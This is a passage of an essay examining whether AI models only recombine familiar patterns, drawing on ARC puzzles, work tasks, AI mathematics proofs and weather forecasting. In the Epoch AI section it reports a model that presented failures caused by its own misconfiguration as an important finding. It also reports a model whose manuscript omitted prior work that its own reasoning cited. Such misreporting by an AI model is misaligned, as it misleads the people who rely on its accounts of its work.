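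If a model has practised on similar games, its high score is weaker evidence of intelligence as Chollet defines it, but the practice does less to support the claim that models only extrapolate from patterns in their training data. A model that practised on thousands of games and can work out the rules of another has learned something general about games, much as Lake and Baroni's network learned to combine words whose meanings kept changing. We don't know how far that skill extends. ARC Prize says that GPT-6 Astra's results don't amount to general intelligence, since the games have fixed goals and the same action always has the same effect in the same situation.

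Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and human cognition at the Santa Fe Institute, has doubts about what such tests measure. In March, before scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose, she said in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (Riley, 2026) that dealing with novelty requires models of how the world works and the ability to draw analogies. She didn't think language models had that capacity yet. Gary Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs explicit models of the world, wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the new system does build them, but that nobody outside OpenAI knows how robust the ability is.

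Mitchell's more specific concern is that a model can get a puzzle right for the wrong reason. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Beger, Mitchell and colleagues asked models to solve simple ARC-style puzzles, each built around a concept such as inside and outside, and to state the rule as well as give the answer. When given the grids as text, the best models matched people's accuracy, but their rules relied on unintended shortcuts more often than people's did. For example, a rule might refer to the numbers that stand for the colours. Such a rule would work on that puzzle but fail on another that used the same idea with different colours.

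This is a good reason to be cautious about scores on single puzzles. It applies less to ARC-AGI-3, where a model that has misunderstood how something works will usually get stuck on a later level. Even there, a high score is informative only if the games are well designed. ARC Prize found that random search could beat some of the games in its preview, and said it would use this finding to make later games harder to beat that way.

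### Familiar puzzles with a change

Altering a familiar task separates a rule from its common instances more directly. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues gave GPT-4 and other models eleven kinds of task, each in an ordinary and an unusual version. One unusual version was addition in base 9, which has no digit 9. To add 27 and 62, we start with 7 + 2, which makes nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. Then 2 + 6 + 1 also makes nine, so the answer is 100 instead of the usual 89. Other unusual versions used a programming language that counts from 1 instead of 0, and chess with the knights' and bishops' starting positions swapped.

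GPT-4 was almost perfect at adding two-digit numbers in base 10 but did much worse in base 9. The researchers also asked simpler questions to check whether the model understood the changed conditions. Across the tasks, models generally beat chance on the unusual versions but did consistently worse than on the ordinary ones. The abilities of the best models in 2023 were therefore partly general and partly tied to the ordinary versions of the tasks.

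Other alterations make a problem easier, as in the river-crossing riddle that Vallor cited, with just a goat and a boat. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) rewrote famous puzzles so that the answer became trivial. Models that could solve the originals often failed the easy versions, and many of their mistakes came from the original solutions.

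The researchers then kept the easy logic but changed the story so that it no longer resembled the famous puzzle, and the models did better. This comparison, which the goat riddle lacked, suggests that a familiar solution had misled the models on problems they could often solve. Vallor was therefore right about why models fail such riddles, but wrong to infer that their correct answers have the same explanation.

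### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, made a broader argument from tests of reasoning models on four puzzles with adjustable difficulty. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves, 10 need 1,023 and 15 need 32,767.

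The models did well on small puzzles, but above a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models started to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi didn't prevent the drop in accuracy. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise to more complex problems.

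Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the test was partly at fault. The Apple researchers had asked for every move, and the list for 15 disks is far longer than those models could write in one answer. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves, the models could write one. Some of the river-crossing puzzles, which had rules about who could be left with whom, were also impossible. With a boat for three, no solution exists for six or more pairs of people, but the study counted the models' failure to find one as a mistake.

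Small error rates also add up over long lists of moves. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time, with independent mistakes, will complete the 5-disk puzzle about 97% of the time but the 10-disk puzzle only about 36% of the time, even though it uses the same rule for both. Most people writing out 1,023 moves by hand would probably make a mistake too.

These replies don't explain every failure. The models were already making mistakes at about 8 disks, where the full list of 255 moves fits easily into one answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could also solve a 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed a river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. The Apple researchers suggested that the model might have seen few examples of larger river crossings in training. The contrast between the two puzzles is the study's best evidence for the pattern claim, because the model failed the one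 with the shorter solution.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) repeated two of the tests. Models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around 8 disks, even when they could give their moves in stages. But they solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed. So the collapse on river crossings came largely from puzzles that had no solution, while the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi was partly real. All these results concern models from the first half of 2025. A model that can run its own programs, as GPT-6 Astra did in the maze game, doesn't need to write out every move.

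### Unfamiliar work

Most work has neither the correct answer of a puzzle nor the clear end point of a game level. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, therefore gave six models 11 tasks like those its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. It graded the results against the standard it expects of its employees.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The models did better on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models.

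The next round, in November, included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra, which had just scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

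Trehan and Chopra (2026) saw a similar reuse of existing ideas when they had AI agents try to produce four machine-learning papers from start to finish. Three attempts failed, and the problems included a bias towards the defaults in the models' training data. Familiar patterns evidently still influence what a model does when the task leaves it a choice. But these results support only a weaker form of the pattern claim, that models favour familiar patterns without being confined to them. They are more relevant to the concept claim, since the models could do much of the work but fell short on ideas.

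Several of the other faults have little to do with whether the task is familiar. A researcher who keeps a first draft, or mistakes a flaw in an experiment for a discovery, has failed to check the work. The games make checking easier, because a wrong theory soon leads to a move that doesn't do what the player expected. In Epoch's tasks, a model could finish a bad piece of research without any visible sign that something was wrong.

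Feedback isn't always enough, either. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described a test in which models repeatedly played a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, with little evidence that they learned from earlier attempts. In another game, Slay the Spire, the best models went from struggling to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty within six months, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026). But that improvement was between generations of models, so it doesn't show that any single model got better with practice.

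## Are AI proofs new ideas or new combinations?

Mathematics is a good place to test the claim that AI can combine existing ideas but can't form new ones. A computer can check whether a proof is correct, and specialists can compare the proof with earlier work. Specialists who have made this comparison for AI proofs have found surprising approaches and original tricks, but the underlying concepts were already in the literature.

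The example of Bombelli's square roots of negative numbers suggests that a concept is new if the existing rules of a field excluded it. The fame of a result doesn't show whether its proof contains such a concept, so someone has to read the proof to find out.

### A route specialists had not taken

In April 2026 Liam Price, an amateur in his early twenties, got ChatGPT to solve Erdős problem 1196, one of more than 1,000 problems collected by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. It concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}, in which no number divides another. Give each number a in the set a weight of 1/(a log a). In 1966 Erdős asked whether the weights in a primitive set of very large numbers always add up to at most about 1. More exactly, if every number in the set is at least x, is it true that

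Σ 1/(a log a) ≤ 1 + a term that shrinks to zero as x grows?

Mathematicians had proved this with about 1.4 in place of the 1.

ChatGPT's proof uses the von Mangoldt function, which dates from the nineteenth century. The function assigns log p to every power of a prime p and zero to all other numbers. Its values over the divisors of any number n add up to log n. For 12, the divisors with nonzero values are 2, 3 and 4, whose values are log 2, log 3 and log 2, and these add up to log 12.

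We can restate the argument as a random walk that starts at a large number and keeps dividing. At each step it divides n by one of these prime powers, with a probability equal to that prime power's share of log n. From 12, it goes to 6 with a probability of 28%, to 4 with 44% and to 3 with 28%. Each number it reaches divides all the earlier ones, so the walk can visit at most one member of a primitive set. With a suitable choice of starting points, the chance that it visits a large number a is about 1/(a log a). For a primitive set of large numbers, the values of 1/(a log a) therefore add up to at most about 1.

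*AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that people who had tried the problem began by translating it into the language of probability. ChatGPT kept the original language, although the mathematician Terence Tao says its solution implicitly links whole numbers to probability. Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, compared the solution to a chess opening that nobody had considered because of "human aesthetics and convention". Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto was less enthusiastic. He called the result "reasonably interesting", which was still more than he said of earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems.

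This is better evidence against the pattern claim than against the concept claim. A model that could only follow the common pattern in the literature would have started with probability, as the specialists did. But the von Mangoldt function is more than a century old, and ChatGPT used it within the existing rules.

### Points one unit apart

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a better-known Erdős conjecture, from 1946. It concerns the maximum number of pairs of points that can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a plane.

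A square grid has many pairs of points the same distance apart, because some distances occur in several directions. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so each point far from the edge has 16 others at a distance of √65. If we shrink the grid until √65 becomes 1, we get nearly 8 pairs at distance 1 per point. Numbers with more such representations give more pairs per point, but this gain grows very slowly as we add points. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed δ above zero, n points have fewer than n^(1+δ) such pairs once n is large enough. The model found arrangements that exceed this limit for some fixed δ.

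The grid's repeated distances come from how numbers factor in the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + b√−1 where a and b are integers. Algebraic number theorists study many larger systems of this kind, and the model used some of them to build its arrangements. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, nobody had successfully applied ideas from algebraic number theory to the problem before.

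OpenAI published comments by nine leading mathematicians alongside the proof. Tim Gowers wrote that if a person had submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation", and that no earlier AI proof came close. Jacob Tsimerman called it "a really impressive piece of work". Gowers and Tsimerman were judging the proof's quality and importance, so their praise is compatible with Schneier and Rafi's view that the result is a clever use of known techniques.

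Within weeks, people had substantially improved the result. Four mathematicians then used related methods to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, according to which a set of real numbers with few different sums must have many different products. This usefulness beyond the original problem suggests that the idea was important, but the number systems were not new.

### An original idea from similar methods

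Experts can call an idea original without meaning that it is a new concept. Gowers gave GPT-5.5 Pro some open problems by the number theorist Mel Nathanson about sets of whole numbers and the sums they produce. One question was how large the numbers in such a set have to be for it to have certain properties. Nathanson had an exponential bound, and in 17 minutes the model found a construction with a quadratic bound, which is the best possible. To illustrate the difference, when k = 20, 2ᵏ is 1,048,576 and k² is 400.

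The Decoder's *Fields Medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered "PhD-level" math research* describes the model's work on a harder, more general version, for which Isaac Rajagopal, an MIT student, had already proved an exponential bound. Gowers gave the model Rajagopal's paper and asked it to improve the result. Rajagopal judged its first improvement a "routine modification" of his own work. Gowers then asked for a much stronger bound, and the model reduced the bound from exponential to polynomial. It did this by fitting certain algebraic structures into a much smaller range of numbers without losing the properties the proof needed.

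As far as Rajagopal could tell, the main idea was "completely original". He said he would have been very proud to think of it after a week or two. He also said the model had proved it with methods similar to his own. Gowers thought the work would make a reasonable chapter of a PhD thesis but wasn't amazing, because it relied heavily on Rajagopal's ideas.

Rajagopal's verdict is credible because he knew the problem very well and called the model's first attempt routine. It is evidence against the claim that AI never has ideas of its own. It doesn't refute the concept claim, because the model found a better construction within an existing framework.

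### A surprising synthesis

In October OpenAI published its model's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which is the most famous conjecture about prime numbers. Both concern the zeta function, which encodes how the primes are distributed and equals zero at certain complex numbers. The Riemann hypothesis is that all of these zeros with a real part between 0 and 1 have a real part of exactly ½ (Cook, 2026, *Consequences of progress toward the Riemann Hypothesis*). The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is that these real parts are all below some fixed number less than 1. The proof shows that none is greater than 7/8.

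We can also state the conjecture as a claim about a sum. Each whole number gets the value 1 if it is a product of an even number of different primes, −1 if it is a product of an odd number of them, and 0 if it contains a repeated prime. So 6 gets 1, 30 gets −1 and 12 gets 0. The number 1 also gets 1. If we add the values for all the numbers from 1 to N, most of them should cancel. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the total can grow only barely faster than N^(1/2), and the new result implies a similar limit of about N^(7/8). If we ignore constants and smaller factors, these limits are 10¹² and 10²¹ at N = 10²⁴. Before October, nobody had proved such a limit for any exponent below 1.

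The proof studies this sum as part of a large family of related sums, many of which are near copies of it. Suppose there are 100 near copies, and the squares of all the sums in the family add up to at most 10,000. Then the squares of the copies average at most 100, so the original sum can't be much larger than 10. To limit the total of the squares, the model rewrote the sums in terms of quantities called cubic Gauss sums. A symmetry from a 1977 theory then turned a difficult family into one for which good estimates already existed.

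Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech called OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann Hypothesis "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". The proof uses tools that he and Maksym Radziwiłł had developed for a different problem, and in Georgia Tech's *Dunn’s Research Contributes to OpenAI’s Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis*, he says he did not expect to see them there. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), mathematicians had long expected such a proof to need new concepts, but this one did not. Lichtman called it the most significant achievement of AI in mathematics so far, "by quite a margin".

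The proof is therefore consistent with the concept claim, but it makes the claim matter less. People who say that AI can only recombine ideas often mean that it won't be able to solve the deepest problems. Experts thought this problem would require new concepts, but a combination of old ones was enough to solve it.

An earlier Claude result on the same zeros was also mostly a new combination of existing mathematics. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie exactly where the Riemann hypothesis puts them, and Claude raised the proven share to 67.2%. Anthropic says Claude did this by combining two recent lines of work with a paper from 2000. It credits Claude with the "courage" to analyse all the zeros together, including any in the wrong place, instead of separating those out.

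### The invariant subspace problem

On 2 December Anthropic published a counterexample, found by an internal Claude model, to a question about linear transformations. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains that every linear transformation of a finite-dimensional complex space has an eigenvector, a vector that the transformation only multiplies by a number. The transformation never moves a point off the line through that vector, which makes the line an invariant subspace.

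In infinitely many dimensions, a transformation may have no eigenvector. The shift, which turns (x₁, x₂, x₃, …) into (0, x₁, x₂, …), has none. It still has an invariant subspace, the set of sequences that start with 0, because it turns each of them into another sequence that starts with 0. The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded operator, a transformation that can't stretch vectors by more than some fixed factor, has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero vector and the whole space. The most important version concerns Hilbert spaces, infinite-dimensional spaces that have ordinary lengths and angles.

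There was evidence on both sides. *The invariant subspace problem and Rosenblum operators II* (2026) traces the positive results back to the 1930s, when John von Neumann found a way to produce invariant subspaces for compact operators, which finite-dimensional ones can approximate closely. Victor Lomonosov later extended this to every operator that commutes with a nonzero compact one. But in the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read built operators on Banach spaces that have no such subspace. Banach spaces have lengths but not necessarily angles. In 2023, Enflo announced that every operator on a Hilbert space has an invariant subspace.

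Claude's counterexample shows that this is false. For an operator to have no invariant subspace, applying it repeatedly to any nonzero vector must give results whose combinations come as close as we like to every other vector. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes Claude's operator as a stack of small shifting blocks and reports that the proof passed three independent checking programs. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has published a step-by-step explanation of how the blocks work together.

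The result is too recent for experts to have settled how original it is. They may well call it a new combination too, since shifts are among the most familiar operators in the subject and Enflo and Read had already shown that counterexamples exist in other spaces. But the way the blocks are coupled may turn out to be a new method. The argument is short enough for people to read, so specialists should be able to tell fairly soon.

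### Seventeen million lines

Judging the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis will take much longer. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it in November while working with Claude. *Chipping away at the Extended Riemann Hypothesis* (Cook, 2026) notes that a more general version was proved at the same time. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Reading one line per second without stopping would take more than six months. By comparison, the Lean files for the invariant subspace problem have 3,753 lines.

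A Lean check shows that every step of a proof follows from the ones before it. It doesn't separate the few key steps, which specialists would need to compare with earlier work, from the millions of routine ones. The quasi-Riemann proof came with a 199-page paper that was hard but possible to read. Alpöge has so far released only the code, because he thought it would be inappropriate to post a huge, unreadable document.

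Alpöge's summary suggests where a new concept might be. He describes the argument as a descendant of Stepanov's method, which mathematicians use to prove an upper limit on the number of solutions an equation has in certain finite number systems. They build a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution counts 50 times, there can be at most 20 solutions. Repeated zeros are closely related to derivatives, but there is no obvious way to take the derivative of a whole number. In Alpöge's account, the argument uses long chains of an existing construction called a theta lift in place of repeated zeros.

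If that account holds up, mathematicians may decide that the proof extends the idea of a repeated zero to cases where the old rules gave it no meaning, much as Bombelli did for square roots. Or, after simplifying the proof, they may find that it joins known theories in an unexpected way. Alpöge expects much shorter versions to appear soon, and experts have started work. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a lecture on the proof at Cambridge on 1 December.

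Even if this proof contained a new concept, that would not automatically refute the claim about AI, because a person helped find the proof. Alpöge says he chose the general approach and led Claude to the right setting, and that Claude then got far ahead of him. Claude suggested how long the chains should be. Crediting Claude with a concept would require working out which of them had it first.

### What 38 groups of proofs contain

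The famous cases could be unrepresentative. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, looked more widely at OpenAI's October release, which sorted 722 manuscripts into 372 families of related results. Xie chose 38 families with prominent problems and searched their proofs for new "instruments", meaning lemmas, constructions and methods that people might use again. An AI model read each family, usually picked out up to three such devices, compared them with earlier literature and graded them:

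| Grade | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New | No precedent found, even if the parts are classical | Five colours are not enough for the plane |
| New combination | Known ingredients, apparently combined or applied in a new way | A bound in Hilbert's sixteenth problem |
| Incremental | A refinement or variation of a known technique | Fluid flows that can carry out any computation |
| Unclear | Too little to support a definite grade | Part of a proof in algebraic topology |

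The first example is about colouring every point of the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey showed that four colours are not enough, by finding a network of 1,581 points that can't be coloured this way with four. To rule out five, OpenAI's model proved that if any five-colouring exists, however irregular, then so does a certain well-behaved kind, which is easier to rule out. The only network it needed has seven points, whereas the obvious approach would have been to look for a network even more complicated than de Grey's.

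Another proof rated new shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole numbers. They had hoped to extend the result by finding equations that pick out the whole numbers from among the fractions. The model's proof instead assumes that an algorithm exists for fractions and uses it to build one for whole numbers. One process searches for a whole-number solution while another runs a series of tests on fractions. If there is no whole-number solution, one of the tests must eventually fail, so the procedure always reaches an answer. Since no such procedure can exist for whole numbers, the algorithm for fractions can't exist either.

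A third proof concerns a relative of the invariant subspace problem. It constructs an operator with no hyperinvariant subspace, one invariant under every operator that commutes with the original. In this construction, such a subspace would assign a whole number to almost every point of an auxiliary system. The system has a rule that moves each point to another while preserving the share of points in any group. The model found a commuting operator that would force the number to fall by at least one at every move. The share of points with a number of at least 10 would then equal the share with at least 11, so the share with exactly 10 would be zero. The same would be true of every other whole number, which contradicts almost every point having one, so the subspace can't exist.

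All three are inventive, but a grade of "new" doesn't mean a new concept in Bombelli's sense. Xie's definition explicitly allows all the parts to be classical, and the hyperinvariant proof uses shifts and a standard kind of dynamical system. The boundary between the top two grades is also unclear. Many families received mixed verdicts, such as "combination leaning new", which was roughly the verdict on the quasi-Riemann proof.

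The AI proofs repeatedly used an established theorem in a field where nobody had used it before. For example, a 1983 theorem about maps without approximate fixed points helped to settle a question about an infinite group, and a 2009 theorem about computer circuits helped with a question about prime factors. The survey found no new conjectures and no new foundational theory comparable to motives or perfectoid spaces, two frameworks that reorganised large parts of modern mathematics.

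This supports Schneier and Rafi's reading of the record, but the survey wasn't a good place to look for new theories. The manuscripts were attempts to solve problems that people had already posed, and solving a set problem doesn't usually require a theory that goes beyond it. The lack of conjectures is more relevant to Della Corte's worry about who will decide which mathematics gets made.

The grades are provisional. Claude Fable 5.1 did the initial reading, searched the literature and assigned the grades, and GPT-6 helped with a later review that did not repeat every search. For some families, Claude relied partly on its existing knowledge without a fresh search. Xie warns that the process could miss a precedent in, for example, a Russian paper from the 1980s. Because so many verdicts are mixed, the survey does not count the families under each grade, so it gives no percentage of AI proofs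 that are new.

Claude also found similar earlier work for some ideas that had seemed new. A manuscript on the equations for electrically charged particles uses an idea close to one in a paper by Cheverry and Ibrahim. The model's summary of its own reasoning cites them six times, but the manuscript never mentions them. A reader who saw only the finished proof could easily give the model too much credit.

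However, at least one lemma from these proofs has already been useful. It comes from a proof about three-layer circuits and lets us replace certain logical formulas with weighted combinations of simpler ones. Xie reports using it to prove a new theorem about circuits with any fixed number of layers. Mathematicians can therefore learn more from these proofs than that the theorems are true.

### Measuring how new a proof is

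Expert verdicts are slow, and they depend on what each expert knows. For example, on Christmas morning in 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate who works with Price, announced what he believed was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely by itself. A few hours later, someone pointed out that Erdős had published a solution in 1977. The following January, a team led by Google DeepMind tested its model on 700 supposedly open Erdős problems, solving four and finding forgotten solutions to nine others, according to Quanta Magazine.

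A problem's age is not a reliable guide either. Tao points out in The Decoder's report that a problem may have stayed open for 50 years because nobody seriously tried to solve it.

Proof perplexity is a possible numerical measure. It uses the same penalty for each token as language-model training. For a proof of N tokens,

perplexity = exp((penalty₁ + penalty₂ + … + penaltyₙ) / N)

If the model gives every token in the proof a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. A higher perplexity means the proof was harder to predict. If the model was trained only on mathematics written before the proof, a high perplexity might mean that the proof departs from earlier work.

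Perplexity is based on the average penalty per token, so it can hide a proof's most important step. Suppose a proof has 10,000 tokens. The 20 tokens that express its central idea have a penalty of 5 each, and the rest have a penalty of 0.5. The perplexity is about 1.66, compared with 1.65 without the surprising idea. A routine proof in unusual notation, with a penalty of 0.6 on every token, would score 1.82 and look much more original. New ideas have little effect on a model's training loss for the same reason.

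Looking for sudden peaks in perplexity instead of averages would help. In the solution to problem 1196, the surprise was the decision not to translate the problem into probability, and many of the later steps might have been easy to predict. Researchers could also show the model the earlier papers first and see how far the perplexity falls. A large fall would suggest that the proof follows closely from those papers.

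Even then, perplexity depends on the model that measures it. A model will usually assign fairly low perplexity to its own proofs, since it wrote them by choosing tokens to which it gave high probability. More importantly, perplexity doesn't measure whether a concept is new. A strange but pointless detour would score highly, while a new concept might look obvious once someone had defined it.

First Proof, a benchmark created by mathematicians, uses questions that specialists have answered in their own research but haven't published, so a model can't look up the answers or repeat them from its training data. Castelvecchi reports that anyone could submit AI solutions to a trial round in February 2026. Only one was checked in Lean, and months later it was still unclear whether some of the others were correct. For the next round, planned for June, the organisers intended to check every solution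 by hand and focus on publicly available models.

First Proof deals well with contamination, so a correct answer is good evidence that a model can do more than retrieve a proof. It is much weaker evidence about whether models can form new concepts, because the specialists may have answered their own questions with standard techniques, and a model could do the same. To test for new concepts, the organisers would need to set questions whose known solutions depend on an unpublished concept, then check whether a model arrives at that concept or solves the questions without it. The quasi-Riemann proof suggests that a model might well do the latter.

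## Forecasts of weather, world events and people

Forecasts are a more direct test than proofs of whether a model trained on past data still works when conditions change. The weather, politics and people's lives can all come to differ from that data, while a proof stays valid however the world changes.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. Given the state of the atmosphere, a typical AI model predicts the state six hours later, then repeats the step to forecast days ahead. Conventional systems solve equations for how the air moves. Messori, Lau and colleagues review 73 studies in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) and conclude that AI models match or beat conventional ones on most overall scores.

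Extreme events are rare, so they hardly affect those scores. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested them separately by controlling which storms a model had seen. They trained 25 copies of an AI weather model called FourCastNet on data from 1979 to 2015, with five copies for each of these training sets:

| Training set | What the researchers removed |
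| --- | --- |
| Full | Nothing |
| Random | A quarter of the examples, but none with strong tropical cyclones |
| No strong cyclones | Examples with tropical cyclones of about Category 3 or above, also a quarter of the data |
| None in the Pacific | Examples with such cyclones in the western Pacific |
| None in the Atlantic | Examples with such cyclones in the North Atlantic |

They then tested every copy on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, judging each storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. The third training set had no tropical pressures below 988 hectopascals, while the pressure in every test storm fell below 970.

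The copies trained on the full or random sets forecast the storms' growth fairly well but underestimated it somewhat. The copies that had never seen a strong cyclone typically forecast that the pressure would fall to only about 980. When the researchers started a forecast from a storm already stronger than any in the training data, these copies predicted it would weaken. They had as much training data as the copies trained on the random set, so a shortage of data can't explain the failure. They were about as good as the others at forecasting ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the strong ones, so the usual tests would not have revealed the problem.

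The training data still included pressures this low in winter storms outside the tropics. Those storms draw their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw theirs mainly from the heat that condensing water releases. Training on the winter storms did not help the model predict such low pressures in tropical cyclones.

The copies that lacked strong cyclones in only one ocean did much better there. They correctly predicted that all the test storms in that ocean would intensify, and many of their forecasts were well below 970 hectopascals. In the western Pacific, they matched the fully trained copies on 3 of 13 storms. The model applied what it had learned about strong storms in other oceans, even though its inputs contain clues to location and it could have learned that Atlantic storms never become very strong. This is evidence against a strict version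 of the pattern claim, but the model still needed examples of strong tropical cyclones from somewhere.

### Record rain in Dubai

In April 2024 a storm dropped an average of 60 mm of rain in 12 hours on a 100 km by 100 km area around Dubai. The most in the training data for that area was 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead.

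The researchers suggest that the models had learned from similar storms elsewhere rather than from weaker storms near Dubai, and they call this translocation. To test this, they capped the rain from similar storms outside the Dubai area at 30 mm in the data and trained GraphCast further on the altered version. Its rain forecast for Dubai then fell to just over 30 mm, although it still predicted the storm's winds and pressures correctly.

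This is good evidence that the model carries information from one region to another. It is weaker evidence that the model can't extrapolate from lighter rain, because the altered data showed that such storms never produce more than 30 mm, and even a model that could extrapolate would have learned that false limit.

A model that forecasts too little rain may still be able to go beyond its training data. A third model, FuXi, predicted only about 25 mm for Dubai five days ahead, but its one-day forecast reached 44 mm, well above the local record. Sun and colleagues attribute much of the earlier error to smoothing, in which a model blurs small, intense features. GraphCast also underestimated five storms of 90 to 100 mm elsewhere, although its training data included one of 126 mm.

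The researchers also suggest that if the model represents storms from different places in similar ways, translocation could be interpolation in its internal coordinates. Whether the Dubai forecast counts as extrapolation would then depend on which coordinates are used, as it did for images.

### Heat, cold and wind beyond the record

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They collected every case in 2018 and 2020 in which the temperature or wind at a point on land broke the record for that place and month. There were 162,751 heat records in 2020 alone. HRES, a leading physics-based system, forecast the heat, cold and wind records more accurately than the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi at nearly every forecast range. The AI models underestimated how extreme the records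 would be, and their error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the old record. The researchers concluded that the AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues reply in *Beyond the record* (2026) that these errors could occur even if the models extrapolated perfectly. Each of the three AI models gives a single forecast, and its training rewards it for predicting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40, 42 or 44 degrees, and the local record is 41. The average is 40, so that is the best forecast. If we look only at days that broke the record, the actual temperatures average 43, and the forecast seems 3 degrees too low. On days above 43, it seems 4 degrees too low. The apparent error grows with the margin above the record, even though the model correctly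 forecast the average.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at cases where the forecast itself exceeded the record, which avoids selecting days by their outcome, and HRES still did better. But Van Velthoven and colleagues found that the comparison for temperature depended on which reconstruction of the weather the forecasts were checked against. All three AI models had smaller errors than HRES on heat and cold records two days ahead when checked against ERA5, but HRES did best when checked against its own record of the weather. HRES was better at predicting the strength of record winds under either standard.

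A fairer test is to ask for a range of possible outcomes with probabilities. Newer AI models provide this by producing many forecasts, called an ensemble. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four such models with a leading physics-based ensemble, using this penalty for each forecast:

penalty = ∫ (F(z) − H(z))² dz, over all temperatures z above the record

F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be z or lower, and H(z) is 1 if the temperature was z or lower and 0 if it was higher. Suppose the record is 40 degrees, and a forecast gives a 30% chance of 42 and a 70% chance of something below 40. If the temperature reaches 42, the penalty is 0.7² × 2 = 0.98. If it stays below 40, the penalty is 0.3² × 2 = 0.18. A forecast that ruled out a record would get a penalty of 2 in the first case and 0 in the second. The penalty therefore applies to false alarms as well as missed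 records.

In forecasts made two days ahead and scored against ERA5, the AI ensembles' average penalties were 18% to 34% lower than the physics-based ensemble's for record heat, and 34% to 41% lower for record cold. Their advantage on heat grew at thresholds further beyond the record. Some of this advantage came from avoiding false alarms, because the physics-based ensemble predicted the most extreme heat about eight times as often as it occurred. Only 28 local cases of such heat occurred, too few to show much about how well the models predict those events when they happen. When scored against HRES's record, three of the AI models generally did worse at the old record but better further beyond it. The results for wind were mixed.

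Weather station measurements provide a more independent check. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports that AI models adjusted to current operational data predicted these measurements much better than the physics-based ensemble did, including for record heat.

So AI weather models can forecast beyond local records, at least for temperature. But a record temperature in one place may be ordinary in another, and a global model is trained on data from both. The results don't contradict the cyclone experiment, in which the training data included no comparable tropical storm from anywhere.

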